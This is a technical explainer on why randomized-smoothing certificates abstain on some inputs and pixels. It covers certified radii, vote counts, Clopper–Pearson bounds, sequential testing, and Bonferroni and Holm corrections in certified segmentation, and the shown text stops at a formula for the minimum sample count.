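# Abstention in certified robustness: why some inputs and pixels cannot be certified

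## What a smoothing certificate promises and what it means to abstain

Suppose a neural network labels every pixel of a street photograph, and it labels one pixel on the side of a van *car*. If we add random noise to the photograph and run the network again, it may label the same pixel *truck*. Over a hundred noisy copies, the two labels might split 55 to 45. A method that certifies labels by counting these results leaves the pixel blank because neither label has a clear majority. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, were the first to certify street scenes at realistic size this way, and their certified images show white gaps where regions of different classes meet. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that the competing labels for such pixels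 are often close in meaning, such as car and truck or rider and person.

Randomized smoothing is a method from the field of certified robustness, and a blank in its output is called an abstention. The field arose because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. These are changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker picks to make the network return a wrong label. Researchers proposed many defences that held up in their own tests, but stronger attacks later broke many of them. A certificate is meant to end that cycle with a proof, for one particular input, that no change below a stated size can alter the label.

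Size here usually means the Euclidean (ℓ2) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input values. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a change of norm 1.0 could move one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by about 8 steps each.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary network, the base model *f*. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every input value, and the base model labels the noisy copy, which counts as one vote. The smoothed model is a second classifier that returns the label the base model gives most often under this noise. The probability of that label is the top-class probability, *p*. Nobody can compute *p* exactly for a neural network, so in practice a statistical test on a finite number of votes gives a lower bound on *p*.

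Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the smoothed model's label must hold. Let pA be the probability of the most frequent label and pB that of the runner-up. The smoothed model returns the same label for every change of norm smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. R is the certified radius. The theorem requires no assumptions about the base model's architecture or size, which is why smoothing worked on ImageNet, a large set of full-resolution photographs, when no other certified defence did.

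With only two classes, pB equals 1 − pA and the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

The standard procedure uses this short form for any number of classes. It assigns all the remaining probability to the runner-up, which is safe because the runner-up cannot have more than that. At σ = 0.25, the radii are as follows.

| Top-class probability p | Φ⁻¹(p) | Certified radius R | The same change put into a single pixel |
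|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.063 | 16 of 255 steps |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 0.320 | 82 of 255 steps |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 0.582 | 148 of 255 steps |

A label that wins 60% of the votes gets a radius about a fifth of the one it would get with 90%. At 50% the radius is zero, and below that the short form gives no radius.

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a radius computed from the probabilities of the top two labels can be positive even when the top label has less than half the votes. For example, if pA = 0.45, pB = 0.2 and the remaining votes are scattered over other classes, the two-probability radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.09, but the standard procedure abstains. Some abstentions therefore come from the choice of formula and have little to do with the model. Cohen and colleagues judged the loss small because, in their experiments, the votes that missed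 the top label tended to go to a single rival.

### The worst case behind the formula

The certificate relies only on the fact that, at this input, the base model returns the winning label with probability at least *p* under the noise. If an attacker shifts the input by a distance *d*, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it, and the winning label's probability may fall. The size of the fall depends on where in the input space the base model assigns that label, which is unknown. The proof therefore uses the least favourable base model consistent with the known fact.

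That model turns out to be a linear classifier. By an argument from statistical testing, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most votes disappear when a flat boundary cuts the space at right angles to the attacker's shift, with the winning label on the side that the cloud is leaving. Only distance along the shift then matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud, the shift brings the centre closer by *d*, and the winning label keeps a probability of

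Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

For p = 0.9 and σ = 0.25, a shift of 0.2 leaves the label with a probability of at least 0.68. A shift of 0.32 can lower it to one half, and a shift of 0.4 can lower it to about 0.38, making the other label more likely. The certified radius is the distance at which this worst-case probability reaches one half. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) still builds on the same bound.

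Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve the radius using the vote probabilities alone. For any larger change to the input, there is a base model with the same probabilities whose smoothed label flips. If the base model is a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius equals the true distance to its boundary. But a deep network is not linear, and its smoothed version may be much more stable than the certificate can show. Certifying that extra stability requires more information about the base model than its votes at one input.

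### What an abstention means

The procedure abstains when it returns no certified label. In classification, this happens when the lower bound on *p* does not exceed one half; segmentation usually sets a higher threshold τ, such as 0.75. Fischer and colleagues separate two causes. The true top-class probability may be at or below the threshold, in which case more votes will not help. Or it may be above the threshold, but the test did not detect this because there were too few votes or because a small first sample picked the wrong candidate label. In both cases, the procedure has not found a perturbation that changes the label, because it never searches for one.

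Cohen and colleagues constructed a case in which a test can abstain even though no attack can change the smoothed model's label. The input is a single number and σ is 1. The base model returns one label for inputs within 0.613 of zero and a second label everywhere else. A noisy copy of zero falls outside that band with probability 0.54, and the probability is higher for every other input, so the smoothed model always returns the second label. Yet the certified radius at zero is only 0.1, and a test with 100 noisy copies and a 0.1% error allowance would abstain there about 99 times in 100.

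Logicians would call smoothing sound but incomplete. Its certificates are true, up to the small error the test allows, but a stable output may not get one. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly write that a refusal "does not necessarily imply vulnerability".

An abstention also does not mean that the label would have been wrong. Some evidence comes from a procedure by Cohen and colleagues that needs less computation than certification. It returns the smoothed model's label without a radius and abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, with 100 votes per image, it labelled 65% of images correctly and 23% incorrectly and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 votes, abstentions fell to 1%, while the correct share rose to 69% and the incorrect share to 30%. Somewhat more than a third of the images settled by the extra votes therefore had correct labels, compared with 74% of those answered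 with 100 votes. This makes an abstention a mild warning sign but a poor error detector.

Deterministic verifiers, which analyse the network's own arithmetic instead of sampling, can also leave questions open. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) divides them into complete verifiers, which settle the question exactly by splitting it into ever smaller cases, and incomplete verifiers, which compute a bound that requires less computation. The exact problem is NP-complete, so the running time of complete verifiers can grow very quickly with network size. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that incomplete verifiers may fail to prove a property that holds, a weakness they share with smoothing.

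Even complete verifiers run out of time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 60,000 robustness checks on six small-image classifiers, run with α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, 2,994 checks (5%) ended without an answer, and for one network the share was 14%. The competition scores this as a normal outcome, with ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, none for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for an incorrect result. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, so a theoretically sound method still needs correct software.

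A verifier that does not prove stability may return a counterexample, an actual perturbation that changes the label. Smoothing cannot do this, so its abstentions include both fragile outputs and stable ones that it could not certify. The same mixture can appear in segmentation without smoothing. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) estimates the range of outputs a network can produce under perturbation, and marks a pixel "unknown" when that range covers several classes. Some of these pixels may be stable, partly because the estimated range is deliberately too wide.

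### Three meanings of "confidence"

In writing about abstention, "required confidence" can refer to any of three commonly used quantities, so it helps to check which one the writer means.

The first is the network's own score, such as the 0.97 that a classifier attaches to *car*. It comes from one pass over one input and proves nothing about nearby inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues use such scores as a low-compute substitute for a certificate, after calibrating a cut-off on held-out data. This gives a guarantee on average over many future inputs, without a proof for any single one. The share of inputs that the cut-off rule approves even though an attack has flipped the label stays below a chosen limit.

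The second is the threshold τ, the top-class probability that an output must exceed. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) calls τ a "confidence level" and says it controls the confidence required for certification. The threshold applies to how consistently the base model predicts the same class under noise.

The third is 1 − α, where the failure probability α is the allowed chance that the sampling procedure issues a false certificate. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses "confidence" in this sense. A query has a valid radius only if the certificate holds with confidence at least 1 − α, and otherwise it counts as an abstention. The usual α is 0.001, so if the smoothed model is not stable within the stated radius of an input, the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance, over the random noise draws, of certifying that input. The fraction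 of issued certificates that are false can exceed one in a thousand, because true certificates may be rare on a very fragile model.

"Required confidence" can thus mean τ or 1 − α. Raising either one increases abstentions, but someone who wants fewer of them has to know which setting is responsible. Suppose a pixel's true top-class probability is 0.70. If τ is 0.75, no number of votes will properly certify the pixel, whatever α is. If τ is 0.5, a test with very few votes may abstain, but one with enough votes will almost certainly certify it.

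### Whose label, and is it right?

The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. The base model's label on the clean image may differ from the majority label under noise and may change under a tiny perturbation. A system that certifies with the smoothed model but acts on the output of a single pass of the base model therefore has no guarantee.

The smoothed model can differ greatly from its base model. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that a base model trained only on clean images gives unstable labels under noise, and that certified accuracy (the share of all inputs that are both correctly labelled and certified) then drops sharply. In practice, the base model needs to be trained with noisy images.

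The certificate also concerns stability, and a stable label can be wrong. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a prediction is correct from whether it is "provably stable". Certified accuracy can be low because predictions fail either test. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has examples of both. On one dataset of network traffic, standard smoothing abstained on 68% of samples with one of the language models tested, which explains most of its poor result. On another dataset, the smoothed model was right on only 30 to 42% of samples even before abstentions were taken into account.

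Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label such as *road*, *person* or *car*, so each pixel has its own vote and its own possible abstention. An image from Cityscapes, a standard collection of traffic scenes, has about two million pixels. Pixel accuracy favors models that do well on large surfaces, so researchers also report mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for one class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true annotation assign to that class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over classes, so *bicycle* counts as much as *road*.

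On 100 full-resolution Cityscapes images, Fischer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 0.81 for an ordinary network. The base model, trained on noisy images, reached 91% and 0.57. The smoothed model at σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75 reached 88% and 0.59 and abstained on 11% of pixels. Most of the loss therefore came with the switch to a noise-trained network, before any abstention. Skipping that training can also reduce accuracy. When Niazi and colleagues applied standard smoothing to a face-segmentation network without retraining it, certified accuracy was 90% at σ = 0.10 but only 27% at σ = 0.5.

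## Certifying one input: how many votes are enough

Cohen and colleagues wrote two procedures that count votes. CERTIFY returns a label and a radius. PREDICT, which needs less computation and produced the ImageNet results above, returns only a label.

### CERTIFY step by step

CERTIFY takes an input, a noise level σ, a failure probability α and two sample counts, n₀ and n. Cohen and colleagues mostly used α = 0.001, n₀ = 100 and n = 100,000.

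1. The base model labels n₀ noisy copies of the input. The label with the most votes becomes the candidate, and the procedure discards these votes.
2. The base model labels n fresh noisy copies. The procedure counts the candidate's votes, k.
3. From k and n, the procedure computes a lower bound on the candidate's true probability.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains.

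The third step uses the Clopper–Pearson bound (1934), which is computed from the exact binomial distribution. The bound is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability α. If the candidate wins 80 of 100 votes and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.65 and the radius is 0.39σ. If it wins 8,000 of 10,000, the bound rises to 0.787 and the radius roughly doubles to 0.80σ, although the observed share is still 80%.

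The Python function that Cohen and colleagues recommend returns a two-sided confidence interval, so they pass it 2α and use only the lower bound. Someone who passes α instead runs a stricter test than intended and gets slightly more abstentions.

### Why the candidate needs its own sample

The binomial bound assumes that the label being tested was chosen before the votes were counted. If the label was chosen because it won those same votes, its vote share is likely to be higher than its true probability.

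Suppose two labels each have a true probability of exactly one half, so neither should be certified. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, a label needs 66 votes to pass. A label chosen in advance gets 66 or more votes with probability 0.0009, which is below α. But if the procedure tests whichever label got more votes, either one can pass by chance, and the probability of a false certificate doubles to 0.0018, which is above α.

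Using the same sample to pick the label and to test it against a threshold of one half gives a failure probability of at most 2α, however many classes there are. The chance of passing by luck falls so steeply below p = 0.5 that the worst case is two labels with probability 0.5 each. A single sample is therefore also sound if the test uses α/2, which raises the requirement from 66 votes to 67. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) gives a version of the algorithm that uses one sample for both steps at the full α, so its true failure probability can be up to twice the stated one.

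With separate samples, a wrong guess in the first step usually leads only to an abstention. If another label is the true winner, the candidate's probability is at most one half, so the second sample will certify it with probability at most α.

### The votes a candidate needs

The bound exceeds one half exactly when the probability of getting k or more heads in n tosses of a fair coin is below α, so the binomial distribution gives the required counts.

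| Sample count n | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 | α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63 | 66 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 538 | 550 | 560 |
| 10,000 | 5,117 | 5,156 | 5,187 |
| 100,000 | 50,369 | 50,490 | 50,589 |

Making the test a hundred times stricter, from α = 0.01 to 0.0001, requires only six more votes out of a hundred. The vote share must exceed one half by roughly z/(2√n), where z is 2.33, 3.09 or 3.72 for α = 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. This margin grows slowly as α shrinks, which helps in segmentation, where correcting for many tests makes α much smaller. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many votes.

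These counts are the minimum needed to pass, and an input whose true p equals the required share fails about half the time. The next table gives the probability that CERTIFY abstains, with α = 0.001, n₀ = 100 and all remaining votes going to one rival label.

| True p | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | over 99% | over 99% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.55 | 99% | 57% | 16% | 16% |
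| 0.60 | 87% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 16% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

For an input with p = 0.55, going from 10,000 votes to 100,000 does not reduce the chance of abstaining. The remaining 16% comes entirely from the first step, where n₀ = 100 votes pick the wrong candidate about one time in six. Raising n₀ to 1,000 cuts that error rate to under 0.1% and, when n = 100,000, adds less than 1% to the total number of votes. Cohen and colleagues kept n₀ small because they found that the top label usually takes most of the votes. This is less often true of the images on which the procedure abstains than of typical images.

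Once the candidate is right, a 99% chance of certification takes roughly 170 votes at p = 0.7, 720 at p = 0.6, 2,900 at p = 0.55 and 73,000 at p = 0.51. An input with p = 0.51 has a true certified radius of only 0.025σ, so even a successful test gives a guarantee of almost no practical use.

### The largest radius that n votes can support

Unanimous votes do not prove that p equals 1. If all n votes agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). No input can then receive a radius larger than

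R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001, this cap is about 1.5σ for 100 votes, 2.5σ for 1,000, 3.2σ for 10,000 and 3.8σ for 100,000. A million votes would raise it only to 4.3σ. Here too, α has little effect. For 100,000 votes, the cap is 3.9σ at α = 0.01 and 3.7σ at α = 0.0001.

The cap can make a model look more fragile than it is. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of the images correctly at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, and none at radius 1.0. With 100,000 votes, the cap at that noise level is 0.95, so no image could have been certified at radius 1.0. The same arithmetic gives the minimum number of votes for a required radius. A radius of 2σ needs a lower bound of 0.977, which takes at least 301 votes even if they all agree.

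Below the cap, using fewer votes reduces the radius more gradually. Seferis and colleagues reran the published models of Cohen and colleagues with 25 to 10,000 votes. Going from 10,000 votes to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10, depending on the noise level, and by 18 to 30% on ImageNet. With 100 votes, about half the radius remained. They also showed that for inputs with p above 0.8, the share of the ideal radius that remains is approximately 1 − 1.64z/√n. An operator can use such a formula to stop early when even unlimited votes would not give an input the required radius.

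### Three causes of an abstention

The three possible causes of an abstention by CERTIFY call for different remedies.

- **The true p is at or below one half.** What can help is a different base model, a different noise level or a different certificate.
- **The first sample picked the wrong label.** A larger n₀ helps, and a larger n does not.
- **There were too few votes to prove a true majority.** A larger n helps.

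The second sample often shows which cause applies, if the software keeps the counts for all labels. If the candidate has 3,900 of 10,000 votes and another label has 6,000, the first sample picked the wrong candidate. If the candidate has 5,100, the margin is too small to show whether p is above one half. If no label comes near 5,000, the first cause applies.

Rerunning CERTIFY on the same input until it succeeds is not a valid way to avoid abstention. Each run has its own chance α of a false certificate, so ten attempts at α = 0.001 allow an error probability of about 1%. Anyone who plans to retry has to divide α among the attempts in advance.

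### When the winner has no majority

Some abstentions of the first kind result from using the short form of the radius. In the earlier example with pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.20, the full theorem gives a radius of 0.36σ. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with σ = 1, Voráček (2024) found an average radius of 0.61 with the two-probability formula and 0.50 with the short form (*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*).

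The full formula requires a lower bound for the winner and an upper bound for the runner-up that hold simultaneously. Voráček divides α between the two bounds. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* calls this division invalid because it does not guarantee that the intervals for all classes hold together. The paper starts from the standard correction, which gives each of the c classes only α/c, or a thousandth of α on ImageNet. To divide α among fewer intervals, it uses the first sample to sort the classes into groups: the winner, the runner-up and a merged remainder. If the remainder outweighs the runner-up, it splits off further classes from the remainder. The second sample then tests only three to five groups.

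The objection does not apply if a separate first sample has fixed the candidate. Only two bounds then matter, a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for its rival, the other label with the highest true probability. We don't know which label the rival is, but it cannot have more votes than the most-voted label other than the candidate, so an upper bound computed from that label's count is safe. With 450 and 200 votes out of 1,000 and α = 0.001 split evenly between the two bounds, this method certifies a radius of about 0.22σ where CERTIFY abstains.

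If one rival gets nearly all the votes that don't go to the winner, dividing α makes the result slightly worse. The two-probability formula is most useful at high noise levels and with many classes, where a label can lead clearly without a majority.

### PREDICT and the ImageNet figures

PREDICT draws n votes and keeps only the two highest counts. It tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven, and returns the top label if the two-sided p-value is at most α. The two-sided test allows for either label coming out ahead, so PREDICT needs no separate first sample.

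With two labels, 100 votes and α = 0.001, the leader needs 67 votes for PREDICT to return it. With more labels, it may need far fewer. For example, 37 votes are enough if the runner-up has 13 and the other 50 are scattered among the remaining labels. PREDICT can therefore return a label that CERTIFY would never certify. As the number of votes n grows, PREDICT abstains only on inputs where the two leading labels are very nearly tied, which an attacker may also cause on purpose.

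With the middle step of 1,000 votes added, the ImageNet results at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 are as follows.

| Votes per image | Correct label | Incorrect label | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

One sentence in the paper's appendix gives an abstention rate of 4% for 10,000 votes, but its table and main text give 1%. Each tenfold increase in votes cut the abstention rate to about a third, as the square-root rule predicts if images are spread fairly evenly across the narrow range of near-ties. A prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes and 15 seconds with 10,000.

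These figures are not abstention rates for certification, because CERTIFY also abstains wherever the leading label lacks a majority, however many votes it draws. At the same noise level, CERTIFY with 100,000 votes labelled 67% of images correctly, two percentage points fewer than PREDICT with 10,000. The difference probably comes largely from images whose correct label led without a majority.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

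A fixed sample count wastes votes on easy inputs. If the first few hundred votes nearly all agree, the remaining 99,000 add little unless the user wants a very large radius. But checking the Clopper–Pearson bound after every vote and stopping at the first success is not valid, because each check is another chance to certify the input by luck.

Voráček solves this with confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously throughout the sampling, with a total error probability of at most α. One way to build them is to recompute the bound only when the number of votes has doubled, and to allow the check at 2ᵏ votes an error probability of α/(k(k+1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling continues.

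A second construction tests p = 0.5 with an imaginary bettor, who starts with one unit of money and bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if p were 0.5. If p is 0.5, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 units is at most 1 in 1,000, so the procedure can reject p = 0.5 at α = 0.001 once the bettor has 1,000 units. If p is 0.6 and the bettor knows it, this takes about 340 votes on average. In practice it takes somewhat more, because the bettor has to estimate p from the votes so far.

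Voráček tested how many votes both constructions need to decide whether a CIFAR-10 input is certifiable at a given radius, and compared them with an earlier adaptive method that tries 100, 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000 votes. For a radius of 0.5, the betting method needed 531 votes on average, the doubling method 635 and the earlier method 1,976. Across three radii and two trained models, betting used 17 to 73% fewer votes than the earlier method. Measuring p precisely still takes many more votes, almost 200,000 on average to narrow it to an interval of width 0.01.

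The main benefit for abstention is that a user can keep drawing votes on an undecided input without using up any more of α, which reduces abstentions of the third kind. The test would run indefinitely on an input with p at one half, so a deployed system still needs a maximum number of votes and abstains when it reaches that number.

Voráček also tightened the fixed-sample bound. A count can take only n + 1 values, so the Clopper–Pearson bound's error probability is usually below the permitted level. With n = 100, the 66-vote rule has an error probability of 0.0009 where 0.001 is permitted. The improved bound uses an additional random number to reach the permitted level, and in this case it would certify about 12% of inputs that receive exactly 65 votes. No valid bound can be tighter, but the gain in radius is small. For 100 unanimous votes, the median cap rises from 1.50σ to 1.55σ. The user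 must draw the random number only once, since redrawing it until the result improves would break the guarantee.

### Replacing the votes with a prediction

Two methods from 2026 avoid most or all of the noisy runs at deployment, but their guarantees differ from that of CERTIFY.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the distribution of votes from the clean input. Its predictions on a separate set of inputs are compared with lower bounds from real votes to compute a single safety margin δ. At deployment, the surrogate runs once, and the method subtracts δ from the surrogate's top probability and gives a radius if the result is above one half. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that from ordinary sampling, while one surrogate run replaced up to 10,000 classifier runs. The computation saved exceeds the computation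 used in preparation after about 100,000 inputs.

The margin also limits the radius, since the corrected probability cannot exceed 1 − δ. A margin of 0.05, for instance, would cap every radius at 1.64σ.

The larger difference is in what the failure probability means. For any given input, CERTIFY issues a false certificate with probability at most α. The surrogate's bound holds with a stated probability for an input drawn at random from the calibration set's distribution, so it can fail every time on some rare kind of input and still meet that guarantee. An attacker who chooses the input also breaks the assumption of random drawing, so the method is better suited to measuring ordinary traffic than to defending against chosen inputs.

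*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* treats most of the network as approximately linear around the input, derives an approximate distribution of the class probabilities under noise, and draws simulated votes from that distribution without running the network again. On small devices such as a Raspberry Pi, this was up to 494 times faster. The method then applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the simulated votes, but the bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of them. If the approximation overstates p, more simulated votes will not correct the error, and the method may certify an input on which CERTIFY would rightly have abstained.

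## Certifying every pixel: the threshold and the correction for many tests

CERTIFY tests one label, but a segmentation network returns about two million labels for a single Cityscapes image, and its users need certificates that hold for all those pixels together. Fischer and colleagues first examined two direct ways of reusing CERTIFY, JOINTCLASS and INDIVCLASS, but both fail if even one pixel is unstable.

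### How one pixel spoils the whole image

JOINTCLASS treats the complete label map as one class. Each noisy copy of the image counts as one vote for a whole map, and two votes agree only if the maps match at every pixel. If errors at the image's two million pixels were independent, one map could win a majority only if each pixel changed its label in fewer than about one in three million noisy copies. In practice, neighbouring pixels tend to change together, but the borders between regions still shift slightly from one noisy copy to the next. An exact match is therefore very unlikely, and the method abstains on the entire image.

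INDIVCLASS runs CERTIFY on each pixel separately and gives the image the smallest radius it finds. All pixels share the same noisy copies, so certifying the whole image takes no more network runs than certifying one pixel. But a single uncertain pixel limits the radius of the whole image. If a pixel splits 55 to 45 between *car* and *truck*, its true radius is 0.13σ, and the image's radius cannot be larger, however stable the road and the sky are. If CERTIFY abstains on any pixel, the image gets no certificate, and an image of this size is likely to contain some pixels that are almost exactly tied.

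INDIVCLASS can also issue many false certificates. If each test has up to a 0.001 chance of issuing one, 2.1 million tests could produce about 2,100. Keeping the chance of any false certificate below α requires running each of the N tests at a much stricter level, such as α/N.

### SEGCERTIFY step by step

Fischer and colleagues solved the first problem with SEGCERTIFY, a procedure that abstains only on the pixels that do not exceed the threshold τ.

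1. As in CERTIFY, the base model labels n₀ noisy copies to pick a candidate, here one for each pixel, and n fresh copies to count the candidate's votes.
2. For each pixel, a binomial test computes a p-value. This is the probability of getting at least that many votes if the candidate's true probability were exactly τ.
3. A correction for multiple testing decides which p-values are small enough.
4. The pixels that pass keep their candidate label, and the procedure abstains on the rest. All certified pixels receive the same radius, R = σΦ⁻¹(τ).

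The common radius follows from the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. Any pixel with p above τ has a radius of at least σΦ⁻¹(τ), so that radius is valid for all of them. At τ = 0.75 it is 0.67σ, or 0.17 when σ = 0.25. A pixel with p = 0.99 would have a radius of 2.33σ on its own, but it gets the same 0.67σ as a pixel just above the threshold. At τ = 0.5 the radius would be zero, so segmentation needs a higher threshold than classification. The radius limits the change to the whole image, and all certified labels hold at the same time within it.

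The threshold also makes the statistics easier. SEGCERTIFY only has to test whether p exceeds τ, whereas CERTIFY has to estimate how large p is. When a pixel's p is far above τ, relatively few samples give a very small p-value.

The paper's theorem is slightly stronger than its proof supports. Under the theorem, the thresholded output stays the same within the radius, but the proof only shows that the majority label does. For example, if a pixel has p = 0.80 at τ = 0.75, a perturbation of size R can lower its probability to 0.57 in the worst case. The label still has a majority, but SEGCERTIFY would now abstain because the probability is below τ. An attacker within the radius therefore cannot replace a certified label with another, but may be able to turn it into an abstention.

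The first sample can be very small. Fischer and colleagues used n₀ = 10 for street scenes. Niazi and colleagues were still using SEGCERTIFY in November 2026, with n₀ = 30, n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. In classification, a small first sample caused many abstentions near p = 0.55, but at τ = 0.75 the procedure would abstain on such pixels anyway. For a pixel with p = 0.95, the wrong candidate wins a ten-vote sample less than once in 10,000 times.

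### Two kinds of error and the Bonferroni correction

Each test starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that the candidate's probability p is at most τ. Certifying the pixel means rejecting that assumption. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means issuing a false certificate. A type II error is failing to reject a false one, which here means abstaining on a pixel whose p is above τ. SEGCERTIFY guarantees only that type I errors are rare, so a procedure that abstained on every pixel would meet the same guarantee.

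The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one type I error in an image. SEGCERTIFY keeps this rate at or below α, so with α = 0.001, on average at most one image in a thousand should contain a false certificate. The guarantee applies to each image separately, so over a test set of 100 images, the chance of at least one false certificate can be as high as 10%.

The simplest way to control this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a pixel only if its p-value is at most α/N. A Cityscapes image has N = 1024 × 2048 = 2,097,152 pixels, so with α = 0.001, α/N is about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. At τ = 0.75 and n = 100, a pixel needs 98 votes to pass, because the p-value is 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ with 97 votes and 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 98. A single test at α = 0.001 would require only 89 votes.

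The next table gives the probability of an abstention at τ = 0.75, assuming that the candidate is right.

| True p | One test, 100 votes (89 needed) | Two million tests, 100 votes (98 needed) | Two million tests, 200 votes (185 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30% | 99.8% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.4% | 88% | 4% |
| 0.98 | under 0.1% | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 0.99 | under 0.1% | 8% | under 0.1% |

All these pixels have a true p well above the threshold, so every abstention in the table is a type II error. With 100 votes, the effective threshold is much closer to 0.98 than to 0.75. Doubling the number of votes removes most of the abstentions for a pixel with p = 0.95. Pixels closer to τ need many more votes. For example, a pixel with p = 0.80 needs about 5,100 votes for a 99% chance of certification.

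Votes at different pixels depend on each other because they come from the same noisy images and the same network, but the correction is still valid. The textbook *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) shows that Bonferroni's method controls the familywise error rate under any form of dependence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. The method is conservative when tests tend to succeed and fail together, as those at neighbouring pixels do. If the votes at all pixels were always identical, one test at level α, which needs 89 votes, would be enough. Methods that estimate the dependence by resampling could make the correction less conservative, but Fischer and colleagues consider them generally infeasible for so many pixels.

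### How little Holm's correction relaxes the test

Holm's correction certifies every pixel that Bonferroni's does and sometimes a few more. *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate* (Lehmann and Romano, 2005) describes the procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its level. The procedure certifies every pixel before that point. The levels can rise without adding risk because each certified pixel leaves one fewer on which the procedure could still make an error.

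Hemerik writes that Holm gains the most when many null hypotheses are false and the evidence against them is strong. A street scene fits that description because most of its pixels lie on large, stable surfaces, but the gain is still small. At τ = 0.75, n = 100 and α = 0.001, Holm accepts fewer votes under these conditions.

| Votes out of 100 | p-value | Share of pixels that must already have passed with more votes |
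|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | none |
| 97 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 77.4% |
| 96 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 97.3% |
| 95 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.6% |

Once 90% of the pixels have passed, the Holm correction tests the next one at a level ten times looser than the first. Near the cut-off, losing one vote makes the p-value about ten times larger, so the looser level lowers the required number of votes by only about one. In the experiments of Fischer and colleagues, the procedure abstains on an average of 11% of pixels at full resolution. In an image with that abstention rate, a pixel needs at least 97 votes to pass, even at the loosest level Holm reaches. Even then, the procedure has a 74% chance of abstaining on a pixel with p = 0.95.

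The measured differences are just as small. When Fischer and colleagues replaced Holm with Bonferroni on full-resolution Cityscapes images at σ = 0.25, the abstained share rose by 0.16 percentage points. It rose by 1.7 points with a network that averaged its predictions over several image sizes. On Pascal Context, a dataset of everyday photographs, they saw no difference. Their explanation is that most pixels appear to have a p far from τ. Holm takes only about 0.1 seconds per image, so there is no reason to leave it out, but it cannot make up for too few votes.

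### The smallest usable number of votes

CERTIFY's cap on the radius has a counterpart here. A pixel that wins all n votes has a p-value of τⁿ, which must be at most α/N for the pixel to pass. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(τ), which is negative, gives the minimum sample count:

n ≥ ln(α/N) / ln(τ).

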